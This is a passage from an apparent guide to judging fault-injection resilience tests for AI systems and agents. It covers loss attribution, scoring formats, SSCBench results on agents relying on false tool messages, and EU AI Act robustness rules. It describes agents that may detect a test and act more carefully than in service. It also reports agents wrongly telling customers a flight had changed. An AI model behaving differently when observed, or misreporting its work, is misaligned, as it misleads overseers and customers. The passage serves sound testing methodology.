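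In fault injection, the natural primary layer is the one where the tester injected the hazard. Recording where the first symptom appeared is also useful, because an alarm could have caught the hazard there. For the dropped messages, the primary layer is cyber-physical and the first symptom is in the data layer. The injected cause can be the agent itself. In *InfraBench*, which tests agents that manage computer networks and servers, an agent that breaks a network route loses points and doesn't get a new attempt.

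When several hazards occur at once, there may be no unique way to divide the loss among them. In the example with noise and a lost pipeline, removing the noise alone would raise accuracy by 0.26, and restoring the pipeline alone would raise it by 0.22. These gains add up to 0.48, although the total loss is 0.30. The gain from removing each hazard is the right measure for choosing a repair, and Sobolewski and colleagues define a hazard's contribution to failure this way.

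If the hazards' separate effects must add up to the total drop in accuracy, a tester can report each hazard's Shapley value, which is its average effect over both orders of adding the hazards. Noise lowers accuracy by 0.08 when added first and by 0.26 when added second, for an average of 0.17. The lost pipeline averages 0.13, and the two averages add up to the total drop of 0.30.

A failure may continue after its original cause is gone. *SREGym* includes "metastable" failures, in which a brief surge of requests overloads a service and the congestion then sustains itself after the surge has passed. The repair has to deal with the congestion, even though the surge caused the failure.

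### A single score, the worst case or a profile

Expected loss is one way to combine the layers into a single score, and it works well when event rates are known and losses can offset one another. A maintenance manager dividing a budget between sensors and servers has to compare the layers somehow, and using expected loss at least makes the assumptions explicit. But it is a poor choice when one event could be catastrophic, because a hazard that kills someone once in a thousand years may have a tiny expected loss when measured in labels.

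Other single scores depend on weights that the tester chose. *ReliabilityBench* measures how an agent's success rate varies with the number of repeated attempts, the rewording of instructions and the rate of tool faults. It treats the results as a surface and reports the volume under it, which was 0.900 for a simple agent design and 0.875 for one that reviews its own mistakes. The formula covers severities from 0 to 1, but the experiment tested nothing above 0.2, so these volumes describe only mild conditions. The paper also proposes reporting the point at which success falls below an acceptable level, which an operator can compare directly with real conditions.

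*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures robustness to tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. For each, it divides accuracy under that condition by baseline accuracy, then averages the three ratios equally. An agent with ratios of 1, 1 and 0.4 would score 0.8, which obscures a 60% drop in accuracy under one condition. The paper leaves safety out of its overall score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

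Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a formula for failures that cross layers. They describe each failure as a path through some of seven layers, which are physical equipment, sensors, data, computation, actuators, the environment and timing. The formula is

risk = F × R × E × S × A / K

F is how often the threat occurs, R is how exposed the path is, E is how easy it is to exploit, S is how severe the final consequence is, and A is how far the harm spreads. K is the chance of a catastrophe without protective controls divided by the chance with them. Severity counts only once, at the end of the path, so a corrupted reading that leads to a bad decision and then a collision counts as one collision.

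In their example, a warehouse robot has a risk of 2,563,283 and a bank's document-processing agent has a risk of 966,412. Karim and colleagues warn that these numbers are not calibrated to money or physical damage and are useful only for comparison. Even the comparison depends heavily on assumptions. The product of the values they chose for S and A is 2.6 times as high for the robot, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in risk. Another weakness is that K is the same whether a control cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%, so the other terms have to account for the difference. The formula treats those terms as independent, which the researchers list as a limitation. Fault injection could improve such estimates by replacing assumed values with measured ones, particularly for K.

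A worst-case score, like the largest degradation ratio in SensorFault-Bench, can be calculated without event rates. It suits safety approval, where good performance under six hazards doesn't excuse a dangerous failure under a seventh. But the score depends on which hazards the tester included and how severe they were, and measurement noise tends to inflate it. If eight hazards each truly lower accuracy by 0.10 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02, the largest measured drop will average about 0.13. Retesting the hazard that appeared worst gives a fairer estimate.

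A profile lists the result for each hazard separately. It is the best format for engineers deciding what to repair and for published tests, whose readers can apply their own event rates and costs. In the *AgentCheck* tests, an agent using GPT-4.1 mini passed 89 of 120 scenarios and one using Llama passed 77, but on contradictory data the Llama agent passed seven out of ten and the GPT-4.1 mini agent three. Automatic retries raised the Llama agent's passes on timeouts from three out of ten to all ten, but its score on outdated data stayed at three or four with every fix Mazumder and Lia tried.

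## Judging whether a resilience result can be trusted

A test report might state that a system survived 80 of 100 injected faults. That figure doesn't show whether the system coped with those 80 faults or whether most of them never took effect.

### Active and dormant faults

Suppose 40 of 100 injected faults took effect and 20 of those broke the task. The failure rate is then 20% per injection and 50% per active fault. The other 60 faults stayed dormant, as happens when a gas-flow sensor sticks while the true flow is constant.

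The rate per injection can help predict failures in service if faults lie dormant about as often there as in the test. The rate per active fault shows how well the system tolerates faults that take effect. Systems can rank differently on the two rates. If 80 of the same 100 faults take effect in a second system and 30 break the task, that system fails more often than the first per injection (30%) but less often per active fault (38%). Its higher rate per injection may simply reflect heavier use of the faulty part. A report should include the number of faults injected, the number that took effect and the number that caused a failure, and explain how the testers knew that a fault was active.

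*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which tests language-model agents that use tools, counts a fault as triggered only if the altered response reaches the agent. That happened in 1,189 of 1,191 runs. But in five of the 536 runs in the main analysis, the agent never used the false information it received, so those runs can't show how well it copes with the fault.

### Injected and recorded faults

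An active fault may still be unlike anything that happens in service, so the basis for the injected faults is worth checking. In the power-grid study *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, one in five random perturbations sets a meter reading to zero, and the rest multiply it by a random factor. The researchers assumed the distribution of this factor instead of fitting it to recorded errors.

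Perturbations in the grid test last 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to end at every five-minute step, so only about 1% last longer than two hours and practically none last overnight. Real faults can last much longer. For example, a dead sensor battery caused a 16.9-hour outage in the refrigeration system. The grid test therefore covers brief glitches but provides little evidence about long outages. A grid operator could compare the test with its own logs on how long faults last, how large the errors are and how many meters fail together.

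Faults that look realistic may still lead to the wrong conclusions about which system is best, as Agnihotri and colleagues showed by directly comparing artificial and real fog. Single-bit flips are also an imperfect substitute for defective GPUs.

A factory could make its own comparison by replaying recordings of past sensor failures through several classifiers and checking whether the classifiers rank in the same order as under injected faults. The comparison would be rough because the factory may have only a handful of recordings, and these rarely include what a working sensor would have measured, so there is usually no exact baseline.

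### Faults the system has already met

A classifier trained on simulated noise will probably do well in a test that uses the same noise generator. A draft international standard from ISO (2025) on testing neural networks advises keeping test data independent of training data as far as practical. For fault injection, that means testing with different kinds of fault, as Windmann and colleagues did, not just new random numbers.

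Engineers can also tune a system to a test without training on it. Suppose they try 20 fault detectors on the same 50 faulty runs, and each detector truly catches 80% of faults. If the results are independent, the best detector will score about 90% by luck. Testing that detector on new runs would remove this advantage.

Preparing a system for known faults is sensible, and a good score on those faults is valid evidence of how the system handles them. It is weak evidence of how the system handles other faults, so testers should withhold some fault types until the engineers have finished preparing the system, then report the scores for known and withheld faults separately.

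The choice of test cases can similarly bias a result. He and colleagues fixed the order of their candidate cases before running the agents and did not use the agents' results to choose which cases to include.

### Signs that give a test away

A system may also do well because injected faults have a feature that real ones lack, such as the doubled computing time of failed pipelines in the circuit-printing experiment. Similarly, a sensor frozen by software repeats its value to the last decimal place, while a real broken sensor's readings may still vary slightly. An alarm that looks for exact repeats would catch the injected fault but miss the real one.

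A language-model agent may be able to tell from the text it receives that it is being tested. It might then check its work more carefully than it would for a customer, so the test would overstate its resilience. If a proxy labels the responses it alters, as the one used by Iannillo and colleagues does, testers have to hide those labels from the agent.

Testers can look for other clues by giving a separate model a mixture of unlabeled records from tests and normal service. If the model can sort them much better than chance, the agent might be able to as well. Testers can also search the agent's written reasoning for mentions of a test, although an agent may identify a possible test without mentioning it.

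### SSCBench and the claim that an agent ignored evidence

Reports on agents sometimes claim that an agent relied on false information despite evidence against it. To find out when a test supports that claim, He and colleagues built SSCBench.

In one example, a customer asks an airline's agent to change a flight. The booking tool reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged, and the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed. If the agent reread the reservation before replying, it ignored evidence that the change had failed. If it reread the reservation only after replying, or never, it had no such evidence when it replied. A test that records only the false statement would not distinguish between these cases.

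SSCBench uses simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The researchers prepared 30 cases for each of four faults. They accepted a case only if they had found a legitimate series of steps that would let an agent see the contrary evidence before using the false information.

| Fault | False information | Contrary evidence | Evidence came before first use | Agent relied on the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
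| Return date | The return flight is too early | The outbound date in the same response | 149 of 149 runs | 149 of 149 runs |
| Payment type | The payment is in the wrong category | The payment identifier in the same response | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| Item option | The order contains a different version of the product | The shop's product record | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 |
| False success | A change to a reservation succeeded | The reservation itself, when read again | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

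The item-option total is smaller in the last column mainly because that column leaves out control cases. The researchers tested five agent configurations, each based on a different model. An agent attempted a faulty case only if it had solved the same task without the fault. Three configurations ran the cases three times and two ran them once, for a total of 1,191 runs. The table uses only the first run of each case.

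The false-success fault shows most clearly why timing matters. These are its results by model:

| Model | Runs | Evidence before first use | Evidence after first use | No evidence seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
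| All models | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| Runs that relied on the false message | 101 | 17 | 27 | 57 |

The agent relied on the false message in 101 runs. Contrary evidence eventually appeared in 44 of those runs, but only 17 had it before the agent first used the message. Counting all 44 as cases of ignored evidence would make the number 2.6 times too high.

A failure rate also depends on which runs are counted. Agents relied on the false message in 72% of all runs, but in only 30% (17 of 57) of the runs in which they had already seen the evidence against it. In the other 84 runs they had seen nothing to contradict the message, and they relied on it every time. The 72% therefore mostly reflects how often agents failed to check in time. That is also a weakness, but software could address it by rereading the record after every change, whereas an agent that disregards a record it has just read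 needs a better way of handling conflicting information.

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both relied on the false message in every run. V4 Pro never saw the contrary evidence, so its 100% reliance rate doesn't measure whether the model would have ignored that evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna always checked first and relied on the message only once.

The return-date results support the claim that agents can overlook evidence. Two conflicting dates were in the same response, and the agents used the false one in all 149 runs.

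Small details of the interface also had a large effect. The researchers compared 115 matched pairs of runs with and without a cue to read the reservation back. With the cue, the agent reread the reservation in 61 runs, 54 of them before first use. Without it, the agent reread the reservation in only 18 runs, none of them before first use, and relied on the false message in all 115 runs, up from 76. A test whose interface contains such a cue could therefore make an agent look far more reliable than it would be without one.

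Whether an agent appears to recover depends on when the tester checks. In 17 runs, the agent relied on the false message despite having already seen evidence against it, and in 14 of these it still endorsed the message at the end. In another 27 runs, the evidence came after the agent had relied on the message, and in 26 of these it no longer endorsed the message at the end. He et al. recommend reporting separately whether an agent avoided an error, later withdrew it and repaired its effects. For example, a customer wrongly told that a flight has changed may book a hotel before the correction arrives.

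Many studies use a language model to judge agents' records, so the researchers checked several automatic methods against human reviews of 120 faulty runs. A language-model judge that was told which fault to look for had an F1 score of 0.82 for deciding whether the agent had relied on the fault, but it identified the exact step in only 49% of cases. It also wrongly reported reliance in 16 of the 20 faulty runs in which the agent had not relied on the fault, compared with 5 of 32 runs without a fault, so its answers seem to have depended largely on whether a fault was present. Another method correctly identified 93% of the cases in which evidence of the fault appeared before the agent first used it, but only 9% of those in which no evidence appeared. Its results would therefore exaggerate the share of mistakes that agents made despite the evidence.

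He et al. derived their faults from the tasks and tools rather than from records of real incidents, and tested only two kinds of business, so the percentages can't predict how often agents will fail in service. They also don't prove that seeing evidence earlier caused the lower reliance, because the agents determined when they saw it.

### What European law requires

A report may also claim that a system meets legal requirements for resilience. The EU's AI Act sets these out in Article 15, which covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, such systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". The article suggests redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. It sets no minimum score, list of faults or recovery time, and leaves it to the Commission to encourage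 the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement. For AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

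Article 15 probably would not apply to the circuit classifier, because the amending law's introduction says that quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety function. The article is more likely to apply to an agent that protects a power grid from overloads, depending on the purpose its provider states.

### What the standards add

Providers can use harmonised standards to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each standard after publication and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows a listed standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

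CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the end of 2026 as the target for having the main European standards ready. One of them, EN 18286, gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, but it covers a company's quality management system and doesn't specify how to test resilience. The robustness standard, EN 18229-5, is much less advanced. Work on it started on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN. A report from late 2026 therefore can't support a claim of compliance with Article 15 by citing a finished European robustness standard.

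The international series ISO/IEC 24029 is further along but covers only neural networks. Part 1, the 2021 ISO/IEC report mentioned earlier, surveys existing methods without setting requirements. Part 2 is about mathematical proofs of robustness, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023* (2023). ISO lists Part 3, the draft on statistical testing cited above, as under development. *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, a page from Serbia's standards body, ISS, gives 28 April 2026 as the end of voting.

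Under the draft of Part 3, a network counts as robust if its performance drops by less than a threshold. Testers would have to set and justify the threshold before the assessment, but the draft doesn't say what it should be. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% would pass with a limit of 20 percentage points and fail with a limit of 10. The draft would also require testers to examine hazards separately where possible and to test meaningful combinations of them. It advises checking a network again when new hardware changes its arithmetic. It has no measure of recovery time, so a system could pass without showing that it recovers.

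*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that general standards leave providers too much room for arbitrary choices. It proposes shared principles for all AI systems, more specific standards for each field, and a public collection of tests that providers can add to. The case for general rules is that one law has to cover very different systems, and no single accuracy limit would suit both a hiring tool and a power grid. The law therefore sets no such limits, but someone still has to choose them. Until more specific standards exist, readers have to judge directly the hazards and thresholds the provider chose.

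### A reporting checklist

A useful test report contains the following information:

| What to report | Error it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| The system's function, performance measure and minimum level, all chosen before the test | Picking a threshold that makes the result look good |
| Results for the same tasks with no hazard | Blaming the hazard for ordinary mistakes |
| The number of faults injected, active and followed by failure | Counting dormant faults as successes |
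| Where the fault types, strengths and durations came from | Treating a stress test as a forecast of failures in service |
| Which faults the engineers used in training or tuning | Mistaking familiarity with a fault for general resilience |
| Any labels, cues or timing patterns that could reveal the test | Crediting the system for behavior that would not occur in service |
| When an agent saw contrary evidence and when it first used the false information | Claiming that it ignored evidence it had not yet seen |
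| The number of missing, late and refused outputs, and how they affected the score | Making a system look better because it failed to answer |
| Detection time, repair time and the number of runs that never recovered | Claiming resilience from the size of the drop alone |
| The number of distinct tasks and the uncertainty of each result | Treating a chance difference as a real one |
| The versions of the model, software and hardware | Applying an old result to a system that has changed |
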